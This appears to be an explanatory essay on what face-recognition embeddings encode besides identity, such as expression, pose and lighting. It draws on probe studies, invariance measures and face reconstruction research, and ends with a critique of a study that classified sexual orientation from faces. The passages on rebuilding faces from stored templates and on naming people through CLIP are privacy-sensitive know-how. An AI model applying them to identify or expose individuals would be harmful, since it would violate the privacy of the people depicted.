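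The triplet loss also stops short of removing the smile. Take the first woman's unsmiling picture as the anchor, her smiling picture as the match and the other woman's picture as the stranger. With a margin of 0.2, the loss is

$$\max(0,\ 0.5^2 - 10^2 + 0.2) = 0 ,$$

so this triplet doesn't change the network at all.

ArcFace is stricter. It usually learns far more people than its embedding has numbers, so almost any movement changes some of the scores. But the changes soon become too small to matter. Suppose that 100,000 other people's centres all lie at right angles to a picture, and that the picture is at an angle $\theta$ from its own person's centre. With Deng and colleagues' settings, the loss is

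$$L = \log\left(1 + 100{,}000\; e^{-64\cos(\theta+0.5)}\right) .$$

The loss is 10.0 when $\theta$ is 60 degrees, 0.0015 at 45 degrees and less than a billionth at 30 degrees. A smile that moved the picture from 28 to 30 degrees would have almost no effect on training. Some people look alike and have centres closer together, so the loss stays large enough to affect training for longer. Even so, Rubab and colleagues' 2026 results suggest that newer networks with margin losses retain plenty of information about appearance.

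### Neural collapse

Training can shrink the differences between one person's pictures further than good recognition requires. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) describes neural collapse, in which the embeddings of each class of training pictures concentrate around that class's average until the variation within classes is tiny compared with the distances between the averages. In a face-recognition network each person is a class, so complete collapse would remove information about whether a person is smiling in a particular picture from the embeddings of the training pictures.

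However, a network can appear to have collapsed and still hold a lot of detail. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures, into five arbitrary pairs, such as cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 to predict only the pair. By the standard measures, the network collapsed to five clusters, but the two original classes still formed separate groups within each cluster, even after 1,000 passes through the training data.

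The researchers then tried to recover the ten classes without using the original labels. They reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, split each of the five clusters into two with K-means, and trained a linear probe on the resulting groups. The probe correctly classified more than 93% of new pictures, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. They matched groups to class names by trying every assignment and keeping the best, but this choice can't explain such a high score.

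Pictures of one woman smiling and looking solemn are far more alike than pictures of cats and ships, so a network may not keep them as separate. Yang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 natural groups. They found that bicycles and motorcycles mixed together, while buses and trains stayed apart from them. They also found the hidden structure in two network designs, ResNet and DenseNet, but not in VGG, the family that includes VGG-Face.

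Wiles and colleagues' probes showed that VGG-Face nevertheless retains information about facial expression. It may never have collapsed as far as these smaller networks did. Neural collapse appears after a network has learned to classify all its training pictures correctly, and VGG-Face had 2.6 million pictures to learn, some of them probably mislabelled.

### Attributes that separate people

In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Leroy and colleagues measured how much variation remains in five face-recognition networks and which attributes shape it. The table shows average distances between LFW pictures and each network's accuracy in classifying whether two pictures show the same person. The last column gives a rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1.

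| Network | Distance within a person | Distance between people | Pairs judged correctly | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (ResNet-50) | 0.290 | 0.996 | 99.91% | −0.57 |
| ArcFace (ResNet-18) | 0.327 | 0.994 | 99.74% | −0.62 |
| AdaFace | 0.370 | 0.995 | 99.53% | −0.66 |
| SphereFaceR | 0.276 | 0.993 | 99.83% | −0.61 |
| FaceNet | 0.670 | 1.376 | 98.51% | −0.63 |

FaceNet's distances are straight-line distances, so a right angle corresponds to 1.41 rather than 1. The ResNet-50 version of ArcFace made almost no mistakes, although its average distance between images of the same person corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

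The researchers used about 55,000 CelebA pictures of 1,965 people to find out which attributes affect the distances between people. For each of the 40 attributes, they compared distances between pictures that shared the attribute with distances between pictures that differed in it. They used at most one picture per person for each value of the attribute, so that differences between pictures of the same person wouldn't affect the result.

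They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 60% of same-sex pairs but only 35% of opposite-sex pairs are closer than some distance, the gap at that distance is 0.25. A statistic of 0 means the attribute has no effect on distances, and 1 means the two sets of distances don't overlap.

They then measured how much each attribute varies among one person's pictures. If a share $p$ of the pictures show the attribute, its entropy in bits is

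$$H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p) .$$

An actor who is bald in every picture has an entropy of 0 for baldness. One with a beard in 18 of 20 pictures scores 0.47 for beards, and one who smiles in half the pictures scores 1 for smiling. Averaged over people, entropy was low for sex and baldness and high for smiling and a slightly open mouth.

The table's correlations between these two measures across the 40 attributes are all negative, so the attributes that affected the distances most tended to be those that stayed the same across a person's pictures. No attribute came close to a statistic of 1, so none split the embeddings into separate clusters as identity does. Most attributes had a stronger effect in FaceNet than in ArcFace.

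This result is partly expected. A network that separates people well will tend to place them according to lasting features, and an attribute that changes from picture to picture is little help in identifying someone. The measure can also make a rare attribute look stable. If everyone wore a hat in a random 5% of their pictures, hats would have an entropy of only 0.29 bits and would look much more like a fixed trait than smiling does. Many of the 40 attributes are also related to sex, so they aren't 40 independent pieces of evidence.

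### Movement within one person's region

For changes within a person, Leroy and colleagues proposed a measure called invariance energy. They change one attribute of a picture slightly, such as the head angle, and record the direction in which the embedding moves. Write $v_a(e)$ for that direction at embedding $e$, as an arrow of length 1. The energy for attribute $a$ is

$$\mathcal{E}_a(\varepsilon)=\mathbb{E}_{e}\,\mathbb{E}_{e'}\left[1-v_a(e)\cdot v_a(e')\right] ,$$

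where $e$ is a random embedding of that person, $e'$ is another within distance $\varepsilon$ of it, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. If all nearby arrows point the same way, the energy is 0. If they are at right angles on average, it is 1, and the maximum is 2.

The researchers treat high energy as a sign of invariance. They conjecture that a network becomes invariant to an attribute by folding the space irregularly, like a crumpled sheet of paper, so that the same change sends nearby embeddings in different directions. As a check, they trained a small network to classify points from six numbers, only two of which were useful. Across 30 training runs, the four useless numbers had clearly higher energy than the useful ones.

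Researchers tested the face-recognition networks FaceNet, ArcFace and AdaFace on pictures that differed in only one attribute. They used GAN-Control, a generator of artificial faces, to vary head angle, age, hair colour, illumination and expression, and ordinary image processing to change brightness, hue and image quality. This gave more than 120,000 pictures of 40 synthetic people. The networks were most invariant to contrast and illumination and least invariant to head angle and age.

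FaceNet had lower energy than the other two networks for every attribute and at every distance tested, which means it was less invariant. This agrees with its results on CelebA and with those of Terhörst and colleagues' probes, which usually scored higher on FaceNet than on ArcFace. But here too the networks differed in more than their loss, because FaceNet was trained on VGGFace2 and ArcFace on a larger dataset, MS1MV3.

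The researchers also checked whether training could change the energy as expected. For each of the eight attributes, they trained ArcFace and AdaFace further on pictures of 10,000 synthetic people in which only that attribute varied. In both networks, each attribute's energy was highest in the version trained on variation in that attribute. So the measure responds to training that encourages invariance.

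All of these measurements rely on synthetic pictures, and the same generator produced the faces for both further training and testing. Changing one attribute may also change another, as when an older face gets greyer hair. The researchers confirmed that the changes moved embeddings no farther than the typical distance between embeddings of different pictures of one real person. But when they trained ArcFace further on head angles, its invariance on synthetic faces increased while its performance on real CelebA pictures fell somewhat, perhaps because the synthetic faces differed from real ones in other ways.

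Invariance energy does not measure how far an embedding moves. In the example of the two women, every smile moves the embedding in the same direction, so the energy is 0 and the network counts as not at all invariant to smiling, even though the embedding barely moves. The consistent direction makes smiling easier for a linear probe to detect.

Decoding is still possible when the energy is high. Suppose the energy is 0.9, so the average cosine between nearby arrows is 0.1. This could happen if every arrow had about a third of its length along one shared direction, since 0.32² is about 0.1, and the rest of each arrow pointed at random. A linear probe could use the shared part. That may be why Hill and colleagues' probes could identify a spotlight so accurately, even though these three networks are relatively invariant to illumination. The probes would also need the shared direction to be similar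 for different people, which the energy of one person's pictures doesn't measure.

### Spread over hundreds of numbers

In the two-number example, the smile has its own axis, so deleting the second number would remove the smile and leave identity intact. Real embeddings don't separate information this cleanly. Parde, Colón and colleagues (2021) studied how a ResNet-101 recogniser spreads information about identity, sex and viewpoint over its 512 numbers. Their article, *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes*, is the journal version of their 2020 preprint.

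Researchers tested 50 random selections of each size from the 512 numbers. Four numbers matched identities with an AUC of 0.80, and even two gave 0.72. A linear probe identified sex correctly 91.1% of the time with all 512 numbers, and its accuracy fell gradually as numbers were removed. Estimating viewpoint accurately required nearly half of the numbers.

Each number seems to carry partly different information about identity. For 95% of pairs of numbers, the correlation across pictures was weaker than 0.17, so redundancy probably doesn't explain why so few numbers can identify people.

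All 512 numbers differed reliably between people, 71.5% differed between the sexes, and 54.7% differed between viewpoints. The threshold was so strict that chance alone would rarely produce even one such result. But on average, sex explained only 0.45% of a number's variation and viewpoint only 0.20%, close to the share that smiling explained on the two women's map. If the numbers were independent, 32 of them would account for only about 6% of the variation in viewpoint, so a probe needs far more than 32.

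Parde and colleagues ordered a set of axes by how much the embeddings vary along them. The attributes separated better along these axes than across the original 512 numbers in each embedding. Information about sex lay mainly between the axes for identity and those for viewpoint, roughly from the 150th to the 200th, with another peak among the first ten. Each of the 512 numbers combined all the axes about equally, so no number encoded just one attribute. The team found the same pattern in a second network with a different architecture.

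Rotating the map of the two women by 45 degrees shows how this can happen. Let the new numbers be

$$u=\frac{x+y}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{x-y}{\sqrt2},$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the original ones. The first woman stays at (0, 0) and the second is now at (7.07, 7.07). A smile adds 0.35 to $u$ and subtracts 0.35 from $v$. All distances are unchanged, so recognition works exactly as before, and a probe can still find the smile by subtracting $v$ from $u$. But both numbers now depend mainly on who the woman is and slightly on whether she is smiling. Deleting either leaves a number that still shifts by 0.35 with every smile.

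Rotating an embedding doesn't have to change a softmax or triplet loss, because the final layer's weights can rotate with it and distances stay the same. A 512-dimensional embedding has countless possible rotations, so training is very unlikely to produce one in which a single number represents head angle. Deleting a few numbers from an embedding therefore can't isolate identity. Removing whole directions is more likely to work, especially since Schwartz and colleagues found that the directions for identity and expression become more distinct in later layers.

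### Where does the information come from?

The losses explain why a network can keep information about a smile, but not how that information reaches a late layer in a form that a linear probe can use. It may persist from the input image. It may also come from features the network learns during training, either because smiles help to identify people or because features that capture identity also respond to smiles.

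To study what information survives training, Hermann and Lampinen used pictures of simple objects, each with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. Linear probes could already detect all three properties in the upper layers of untrained networks, colour most easily. The researchers then trained networks to name one property while the other two varied independently of it. Training made the named property easier to decode and the others harder, but probes still detected the others more often than chance, so some information can survive training even when the task doesn't need it.

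Colour and overall brightness in a face picture could survive in this way. Expression is harder to explain as a leftover, because Schwartz and colleagues' probe barely beat chance at reading expression from an untrained network. The information may still be present in the untrained network, but identity training evidently made it much easier to extract.

During training, a face-recognition network seems to first gain information about head angle and then lose some of it. Dhar and colleagues trained a second neural network to estimate the mutual information between an embedding and an attribute, which they call the attribute's expressivity. It is zero if the embedding contains no information about the attribute. In the final layer of their ResNet-101, the expressivity of yaw (the head's left-right angle) peaked at 1.13 within the first 25,000 training steps, then fell to 0.68 after 100,000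 steps and 0.59 after 200,000.

The expressivity of age, by contrast, hardly declined overall. It was 1.22 after 50,000 steps, 1.39 after 100,000 and 1.19 after 200,000. The researchers conclude that age matters more than yaw for recognising people. That would make sense if age helps to identify people in the training pictures, as it can when most pictures of a person were taken within a short period.

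Dhar and colleagues also rank the attributes in the finished network, with age first, then sex, then yaw. This ranking is weaker evidence than the changes during training. They acknowledge that age varies more than the other attributes in their test pictures, which can raise its score. Sex has only two labels, so it can provide at most one bit of information, however well the embedding records it.

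Between the last pooling layer and the final layer, the expressivity of yaw fell by more than half, from 1.23 to 0.59, but the error of a linear probe only rose from 11.57 to 11.65 degrees. The final layer may discard mainly information that a linear probe couldn't use. Or the estimates may differ because the pooling layer has four times as many numbers.

Attributes that help to identify people, such as a lasting hairstyle, would persist because they are useful for the task. Hermann and Lampinen found that when two properties predicted the answer equally well, networks favoured the one that was easier to decode before training. They favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, and sometimes the other property became harder to decode than in an untrained network. In other experiments, which used lists of ones and zeros, an easy but less reliable clue could suppress a harder, more reliable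 one. By analogy, a face-recognition network might favour hair over the exact shape of a nose, although these experiments did not use faces.

*The Good, the Better, and the Best* offers indirect evidence that face-recognition networks learn shortcuts from attributes associated with particular people. It interprets the gains from unlearning non-identity attributes as a sign of such shortcuts. Thick beards also seem to interfere with recognition, since adding them caused many failed matches in *CounterFace*.

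But usefulness for identification can't explain everything that embeddings retain. Probes detect smiling well, even though it varies a great deal among one person's pictures and reveals little about identity. Embeddings also retain head angle, which is an even poorer clue to identity.

In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) tested more directly whether an attribute must be useful in training for a network to encode it. They trained small networks to tell men from women in face pictures, then trained probes on the last hidden layer to predict race. The probes were right 62.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for always guessing the most common race. When the researchers trained the networks on faces of only one race, the probes were still right 60.8% to 62.0% of the time on faces of four races. Race never varied in those networks' training data, so it could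 not have been a useful clue.

In another experiment, a network was trained only to tell men from women. A probe of that network still picked the right person from about 500 candidates 33.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the baseline. Knowing someone's sex would only about halve the number of candidates, so the network must have retained much more information about the face than sex alone.

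Song and Shmatikov suggest that complex training data leads networks to learn general features that work for many tasks. They found that the early layers of networks trained for different tasks were very similar. When they trained networks on the same number of pictures from either 50 or 500 people, the network trained on 500 people moved farther from its random starting point, which fits the idea that varied data leads to richer features. However, they compared their race probes with a simple baseline and not with an untrained network, so skin colour may have passed through without the networks learning anything about it.

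One experiment used a network trained on identity. From the embeddings of two heads cropped from personal photo albums, a probe predicted with 88.0% accuracy whether both came from the same photograph, compared with 68.5% for the baseline. The probe could have used shared lighting or image quality, which are not part of anyone's identity. But friends often appear in photographs together, so it might have used identity information to learn who tends to appear with whom.

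General features most plausibly explain why information about expression remains. To recognise a woman by her mouth, a network has to respond to its shape, which changes when she smiles. Schwartz and colleagues' comparison networks support this explanation, since even training on pictures of land made expressions easier to decode, though training on identity helped more.

A controlled experiment could show how much a trait's usefulness for identifying people affects how well a network encodes it. Researchers could generate synthetic people and train identical networks on them, varying only how strongly smiling is tied to identity. In one version, everyone would smile in half of their pictures. In the other, some people would always smile and the rest never would. If a probe detected smiles in new people equally well in both cases, the usefulness of smiling as a clue would have made no difference.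 Hermann and Lampinen ran a similar test with their simple objects, training networks to recognize one property while making a second property a partial clue to the answer. The second property became no easier or harder to decode until its correlation with the answer was quite high.

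## Can the original picture be rebuilt from an embedding?

Software can rebuild a rough likeness of the original picture from an embedding, often including the head angle, the lighting and accessories such as glasses. It cannot rebuild an exact copy. VGG-Face reduces the 150,528 numbers in a cropped picture to an embedding of 4,096, so many slightly different pictures have nearly the same embedding.

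A probe tests only for attributes that researchers thought to label, while a reconstruction can reveal something nobody was looking for, such as part of the background. But some of the detail in a reconstruction may come from the generator, the network that draws the picture. If most faces in the generator's training data smile, it may draw a smile whatever the embedding contains. A good check is to rebuild two pictures of the same person that differ in expression or lighting. If the rebuilt pictures differ in the same way, the difference must have come from the embeddings, because the person and the generator are the same.

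### A decoder limited to neutral faces

In *Synthesizing Normalized Faces from Facial Identity Features*, Cole, Belanger and colleagues (2017) assumed that FaceNet had already removed any variation unrelated to identity. They therefore trained a decoder, a network that turns embeddings back into pictures, to produce only evenly lit, front-facing faces with neutral expressions.

The training examples came from the 2.6 million pictures collected for VGG-Face. Software rejected pictures that were blurry or showed strong emotions, eyeglasses or heads turned or tilted by more than 5 degrees, which left about 12,000. Averaging at least three pictures of each of roughly 1,000 people evened out the lighting, and blending the resulting faces with one another produced a million training examples.

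The decoder produced much the same neutral face from each of several ordinary photographs of one person, even when the person wore sunglasses or a hat. The team got its best results from a 1,024-number layer of FaceNet, but VGG-Face's fc7 layer gave comparable results.

These neutral faces aren't evidence that the embedding lacks a smile, because the decoder never learned to draw one. On the map of the two women, a decoder that used only the first number would draw the same unsmiling woman whether or not the second number recorded a smile. Wiles and colleagues' probes found information about expression in fc7. But the decoder's steady output does suggest that changes of pose and lighting affect the embedding much less than a change of person.

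### Decoding the whole picture

In *Deep Face Decoder* (2024), Križaj, Plesh and colleagues trained decoders to reproduce the original picture, whatever its pose, lighting or expression. To limit invented detail, they avoided the adversarial training that makes many generated faces look realistic. They trained the decoders to minimise squared differences between the original and rebuilt pictures in their pixels, their edges and the activations they produce in a face-recognition network.

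Squared error discourages guessing. Suppose an embedding leaves it equally likely that a pixel is black (0), because the person wears sunglasses, or skin-coloured (200). Choosing either value gives an average squared error of 20,000, while choosing 100 gives 10,000. In general, the picture with the lowest expected squared pixel error is the average of all the pictures that fit the embedding:

$$D(e)=\mathbb{E}[\,x\mid e\,] ,$$

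where $e$ is the embedding and $x$ the original picture. Missing information therefore tends to appear as a blur. The average can still contain a guess, however. If people who look like a certain man usually wear ties, the decoder may draw a faint tie.

The researchers compared two recognisers. One had VGG-Face's design and a 4,096-number embedding, although the paper describes it as trained on VGGFace2. The other was a ResNet-50 with a 2,048-number embedding. Pictures rebuilt from the VGG embeddings kept much of the original pose, accessories and background, while those from the ResNet embeddings lost most of them. The VGG reconstructions also had roughly half the squared error per pixel, a difference of about 3 decibels on a standard measure of picture error. Embedding length probably doesn't explain this, because a 512-number embedding from the same VGG network gave reconstructions of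 similar quality.

The team then took 500 pictures of one person, grouped similar embeddings, averaged each group and decoded the averages. With the VGG network, the decoded faces differed in expression, head angle, hats and sunglasses. Because all the pictures showed the same person, these differences are stronger evidence than a single good likeness that the embeddings encode more than identity. The ResNet faces also differed, but less. When the team instead averaged randomly chosen embeddings of this person, the decoded face became more frontal, neutral and evenly lit as they added pictures.

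In another comparison, ResNet-50 networks trained with softmax and with ArcFace loss both gave reconstructions that varied in pose, lighting and expression. So ResNet-50 embeddings seem to hold less of this information than VGG embeddings, but still some. The researchers judged these attributes by eye, so they can't say how large the difference is.

Even these decoders sometimes drew things that weren't there. When the team covered the eyes with a plain block, every decoder drew glasses, and when they covered the mouth, the decoders mostly drew an open, smiling mouth. The recogniser may have encoded the block much as it encodes glasses, or the decoder may have turned an unfamiliar embedding into the nearest familiar face.

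### Searching for a face that matches

Li and colleagues used a generator that produces realistic faces, StyleGAN2, to rebuild pictures from the embeddings of a network trained on VGGFace2. StyleGAN2 turns a list of numbers $z$, called a latent code, into a picture $g(z)$. With $F$ for the recogniser and $d$ for the target embedding, the team searched for the code that minimises

$$L_{\text{ID}}(z)=\|F(g(z))-d\|^2 .$$

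The search generates a face from a code, computes the face's embedding, adjusts the code to bring that embedding closer to the target, and repeats. The search can get stuck on a poor match, so the researchers trained another network to predict a good starting code. They made its training data by generating random faces and recording their embeddings.

The search produced recognisable likenesses but often got the pose, expression, lighting, background and clothing wrong. The embedding may still have contained this information. On the two women's map, suppose the target is the first woman smiling, at (0, 0.5), and the search starts from the second woman unsmiling, at (10, 0). Finding the right woman reduces the squared distance from 100.25 to 0.25, and adding her smile removes the rest. A search that stops slightly early will therefore have the right person with the wrong expression.

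Li and colleagues therefore added two constraints, using the probes they had trained to predict facial points and colours from an embedding. The full search minimises

$$L_{\text{ID}}(z)+0.0006\,L_{\text{points}}(z)+0.01\,L_{\text{colours}}(z) ,$$

where $L_{\text{points}}$ is the squared difference between the facial points predicted from the target embedding and those found in the generated face, and $L_{\text{colours}}$ does the same for the colour histogram. Both predictions come from the embedding alone, so the search still never uses the original picture. The constraints give more weight to information that barely affects the distance between embeddings.

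In the examples the team shows, adding the facial points largely corrected the pose, and adding the colours brought the lighting and skin tone closer to the original. The researchers also rebuilt pairs of pictures of the same person, and the results reflected the differences in lighting, expression and pose. Large head turns often came out too small, because StyleGAN2 is biased towards frontal faces. In one failed example the head pointed the wrong way, which the team attributes to both this bias and inaccurate facial points.

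The measured results barely improved. On 84 test pictures, the two constraints together reduced the mean squared error from 2.05 to 2.03, while the facial points alone raised it to 2.14. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures, rose from 0.14 to 0.15. These measures compare pictures pixel by pixel or patch by patch, so a slightly misplaced face can score badly even if its pose is right. Still, the evidence that pose and lighting were recovered comes mainly from chosen examples.

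Li's doctoral thesis, *Reconstruction meets Recognition* (2024), covers the same experiments. Li treats facial points as non-identity information but acknowledges that they also reflect the shape of the face. Some of the visible improvement could therefore come from a better match to a long face or a wide jaw.

The evidence for background and clothing is weaker still. The colour histogram doesn't record where each colour is, so it can't specify a red scarf or a bookshelf. The researchers left recovering solid background objects to future work. Any collar or hat in a rebuilt picture could come from a weak trace in the embedding or from what StyleGAN2 usually generates around such a face.

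To test whether the rebuilt faces kept the person's identity, the team compared them with the originals using VGG-Face, which was not used in the search. The average cosine similarity was 0.77, compared with 0.40 for an earlier method that also worked from an embedding. But VGG-Face responds to more than identity, so a better match in pose or expression may also have raised the score.

### Using a general image generator

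Rubab and colleagues avoided both a trained decoder and a search. They used two public image generators, Kandinsky 2.2 and Stable unCLIP, which draw a picture from a CLIP embedding. To convert a face embedding $a$ into a CLIP embedding $c$, they fitted a matrix $W$ on pictures for which they had both, minimising

$$\sum_i \left\|(a_i-\mu_a)W-(c_i-\mu_c)\right\|^2 ,$$

where $\mu_a$ and $\mu_c$ are the average embeddings. They fitted it on 3,500 pictures of 350 celebrities and tested it on 1,500 pictures of 150 others.

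CLIP was then used to check whether each generated face matched the original on seven attributes: sex, age group, eyeglasses, beard, expression, hair shade and baldness. Eyeglasses, beard, expression and hair shade are clearly separate from identity. Age and baldness also change in the same person, but usually over years, and sex is a lasting trait.

The table shows the average agreement. The ceiling comes from giving the generator CLIP's own embedding of the original picture. The researchers estimated the chance level using face embeddings that were either unconverted or converted with a random matrix.

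| Generator | Ceiling | Four face-recognition networks | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandinsky 2.2 | 87.3% | 80.0–82.7% | 60.8–62.6% |
| Stable unCLIP | 82.7% | 76.5–79.6% | 58.2–59.8% |

The face embeddings scored 70% to 86% of the way from the higher chance score to the ceiling. Chance agreement is well above half, partly because attributes such as baldness and eyeglasses have the same answer for most people. Unconverted embeddings scored about 60%, even though the generators usually turned them into pictures of something other than a face.

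These averages don't establish how well the non-identity attributes survived. If sex, age group and baldness always agreed and the other four attributes agreed only 60% of the time, the average would be

$$\frac{3\times100\%+4\times60\%}{7}=77\% ,$$

which is within the range that the face embeddings achieved. Separate scores for each attribute would settle this, especially for pictures of the same person with and without glasses or a smile.

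The generated faces preserved identity poorly. The researchers used ArcFace and AdaFace to compare each generated face with its original, and the average cosine similarities were between 0.04 and 0.16. Real pictures of the same person averaged about 0.5 and pictures of different people 0.08, so the generated faces were hardly more like the originals than strangers were. With CLIP's own embeddings, the similarity was still only 0.10 to 0.17, which suggests that the generators were the main limit.

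The converted embeddings did contain information about identity. The team compared them with CLIP's embeddings of 500 celebrity names, and the closest name was correct 63.0% of the time for the best face network and 16.7% for ArcFace. Guessing would be correct 0.2% of the time. The generators could draw a person of the right age and sex whose face was not recognisable, while Cole and colleagues' decoder drew recognisable faces but did not reproduce their expressions. An embedding may therefore contain information that is missing from the reconstruction.

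### Shape, expression and pose

In *Understanding Deep Face Representation via Attribute Recovery*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used reconstruction to rank facial attributes. They recovered the attributes from embeddings in two stages and measured how much each mattered to the recogniser. According to Leroy and colleagues' summary of the results, recognisers prioritise shape, such as the jawline and facial proportions, over expression and head pose.

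This agrees with Colón and colleagues' and Parde and colleagues' results, in which embeddings differed mainly by person and much less by head angle.

Terhörst and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite, since their probes detected smiles from FaceNet embeddings more accurately than pointy noses or oval faces. But inconsistent labels may have lowered the scores for face shape. Measurements of jaws and noses from laser scans would give a fairer comparison.

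Probes also measure what an embedding contains rather than what the recogniser relies on. Ren and colleagues' ranking therefore suggests that shape matters more for recognition, but not that an embedding contains only shape.

### What this means for stored templates

Well-designed systems store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled version that is very hard to reverse, and the system compares hashes when someone logs in. Hashing doesn't work for faces, because two photographs of one person give slightly different embeddings and even a small difference changes a hash completely. Li and colleagues conclude that systems must keep the raw embedding. They contrast this with a 2021 advertisement for Face ID in which Apple said that nobody could recreate a user's likeness from the stored value, but they did not test Face ID itself.

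A stolen template could therefore reveal details of the photograph it was made from, as well as who the person is. Keeping the recogniser's design secret gives little protection. Križaj and colleagues got similar reconstructions whether or not they used the recogniser's internal numbers to train their decoder, so a thief would need only a collection of pictures and their embeddings. Rubab and colleagues also needed such pairs, but fitting their matrix took only a few seconds on an ordinary processor. Removing attributes such as expression from templates would reduce what a thief could learn, but templates must retain information about identity to be usable for recognition.

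The risk of being named depends on how often someone appears online, because CLIP learned to link names and faces from web pictures. In a test on LFW, Rubab and colleagues' method found the right name for 11.6% of pictures of people who appear in the dataset once and 95.2% of pictures of people who appear more than 50 times.

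## Can VGG-Face scores stand for the facial structure alone?

VGG-Face scores computed from ordinary photographs can't stand for facial structure alone, because they also contain information about smiling, head angle and grooming, which a classifier trained on them can use. Researchers can get much closer to structure by photographing everyone in the same way, but then it is mostly the standardized photography that isolates structure, not the network.

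The best-known test case is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who used VGG-Face to classify people in dating-site photographs as gay or straight. The study caused an outcry over privacy and ethics, but this section covers only the measurement question of what the classifier was responding to.

### The claim in its authors' terms

Wang and Kosinski chose VGG-Face to minimise the influence of expression, background, lighting and head orientation on their measurements. Its developers had built it to give similar scores for the same person even when these features varied. *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images* (Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang, 2024) later made the same case for a network trained on VGGFace2, stating that its embeddings "tend to subsume distinctive and stable facial features".

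Wang and Kosinski discarded pictures in which the face was partly hidden or turned well away from the camera, which left 35,326 pictures of 14,776 white Americans, half of them gay and half straight. VGG-Face converted each picture into 4,096 scores. Singular value decomposition then reduced these to 500 combinations that preserved as much of the variation between pictures as possible. A logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, predicted sexual orientation from the 500 numbers. The researchers divided the people into 20 groups, trained the classifier on 19, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until they had tested everyone.

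With one picture per person, the AUC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. With five pictures, it rose to 0.91 and 0.83. Human judges who saw single pictures scored 0.61 and 0.54.

An AUC of 0.91 does not mean that the classifier is right about 91% of individuals. In *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, a note on their study, Kosinski and Wang give the example of 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay. Of the 100 men the classifier ranked as most likely to be gay, 47 were gay and 53 were straight.

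A high AUC also leaves open where the information comes from. Write $w$ for the classifier's weights, and split the average difference between the two groups' embeddings into a part due to facial structure, $\Delta_S$, and a part due to everything else, $\Delta_T$. The gap between the groups' average scores is

$$w\cdot\Delta_S + w\cdot\Delta_T .$$

Training adjusts the weights to make this gap large relative to the scatter within each group, regardless of which term produces the gap. If one group smiles more, the classifier can use smiles to the extent that the embedding encodes them.

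Using several pictures of each person doesn't isolate facial structure. Averaging five pictures cancels one-off differences, such as bad lighting in one photograph, but it keeps the effects of habits, such as wearing glasses in all five.

Wang and Kosinski wrote that their classifier used both fixed facial features, such as the shape of the nose, and changeable ones, such as grooming. But they concluded that "much of the information about sexual orientation is retained in fixed facial features" (quoted in Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024, *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*). Wang and Kosinski connected this conclusion to a theory that hormone levels before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. In their later note, they say that their findings are consistent with the theory but don't prove it, and that they did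 not design the study to test it. The findings can support the theory, though, only if a good part of the signal comes from facial structure.

### Heat maps, average faces and outlines

Wang and Kosinski covered one small square of a picture at a time and measured how much the classifier's answer changed. The resulting heat maps showed that the classifier relied mostly on the face and little on the background. But for women, the important areas also included the hair and neckline, which are not part of facial structure.

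A heat map shows where the information is but not what it is. For example, the corners of the mouth mattered for women, but their position depends on both the width of a woman's mouth and whether she is smiling.

Kosinski and Wang also averaged the pictures that the classifier rated most likely to show gay or straight people. They describe the average gay man as having a narrower jaw, a longer nose and a larger forehead than the average straight man, and the average lesbian as having a larger jaw and a smaller forehead than the average straight woman. They also report that the lesbians smiled less and wore less eye makeup and clothes with higher necklines. Straight men and lesbians more often wore baseball caps, which showed up as a shadow on the forehead. A cap can also hide part of the forehead, so the difference in apparent forehead size may partly reflect clothing.

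The best evidence for structure came from a model that never saw the pictures. Software called Face++ marked 83 points on each face, and the researchers measured the distances between points within each feature, such as the nose or the outline of the face. With $p_i$ for the position of point $i$ and $e$ for the distance between the eyes, each measurement was

$$d_{ij}=\frac{\|p_i-p_j\|}{e} .$$

A logistic regression on these distances had an AUC of 0.85 for men and 0.70 for women with five pictures per person. Using only the outline of the face, the AUC was 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women. Wang and Kosinski argued that grooming could hardly explain this, because people can't easily change the outline of their face.

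These distances leave out makeup, hair colour and background, but they are measured on flat pictures, so they also depend on how far away the camera is. If the sides of a face are 5 cm farther from the camera than the eyes, a selfie taken from 40 cm shows the sides at 40/45, or 89%, of the scale of the eyes. A photo taken from 150 cm shows them at 150/155, or 97%. The face therefore looks about 8% narrower in the selfie, relative to the distance between the eyes. Tilting the head and smiling also move the points, and a beard may affect where the software places the jaw.

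Leuner (2018), in *A Replication Study*, a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, repeated this analysis with different photographs. The distances again predicted orientation, with a score of 0.62 for men and 0.72 for women from one picture, but different features mattered. The outline of the face was the least useful feature for women, and the nose was no use for men. In Wang and Kosinski's study, the outline was at least as useful as any other feature. A stable structural difference should give a more consistent pattern, although some of the change could be because Leuner's pictures came from many countries and several ethnic groups.

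### Makeup, glasses and camera angle

In the most widely read critique, *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell argued that the differences in the average faces reflected how people present themselves. They surveyed 8,000 Americans with 77 yes-or-no questions about appearance, habits and orientation.

Straight women were much more likely than lesbians to wear eyeshadow. Gay men and lesbians were more likely to wear glasses and to say they liked how they looked in them. Lesbians and straight women had poor eyesight at about the same rate, which suggests that the difference was a matter of taste. Straight men were 35% more likely than men attracted to men to have a beard, goatee or moustache, and 75% more likely among those under 31. Straight men were also 29% more likely to work outdoors, which could explain why the average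 straight man in Wang and Kosinski's pictures had darker skin.

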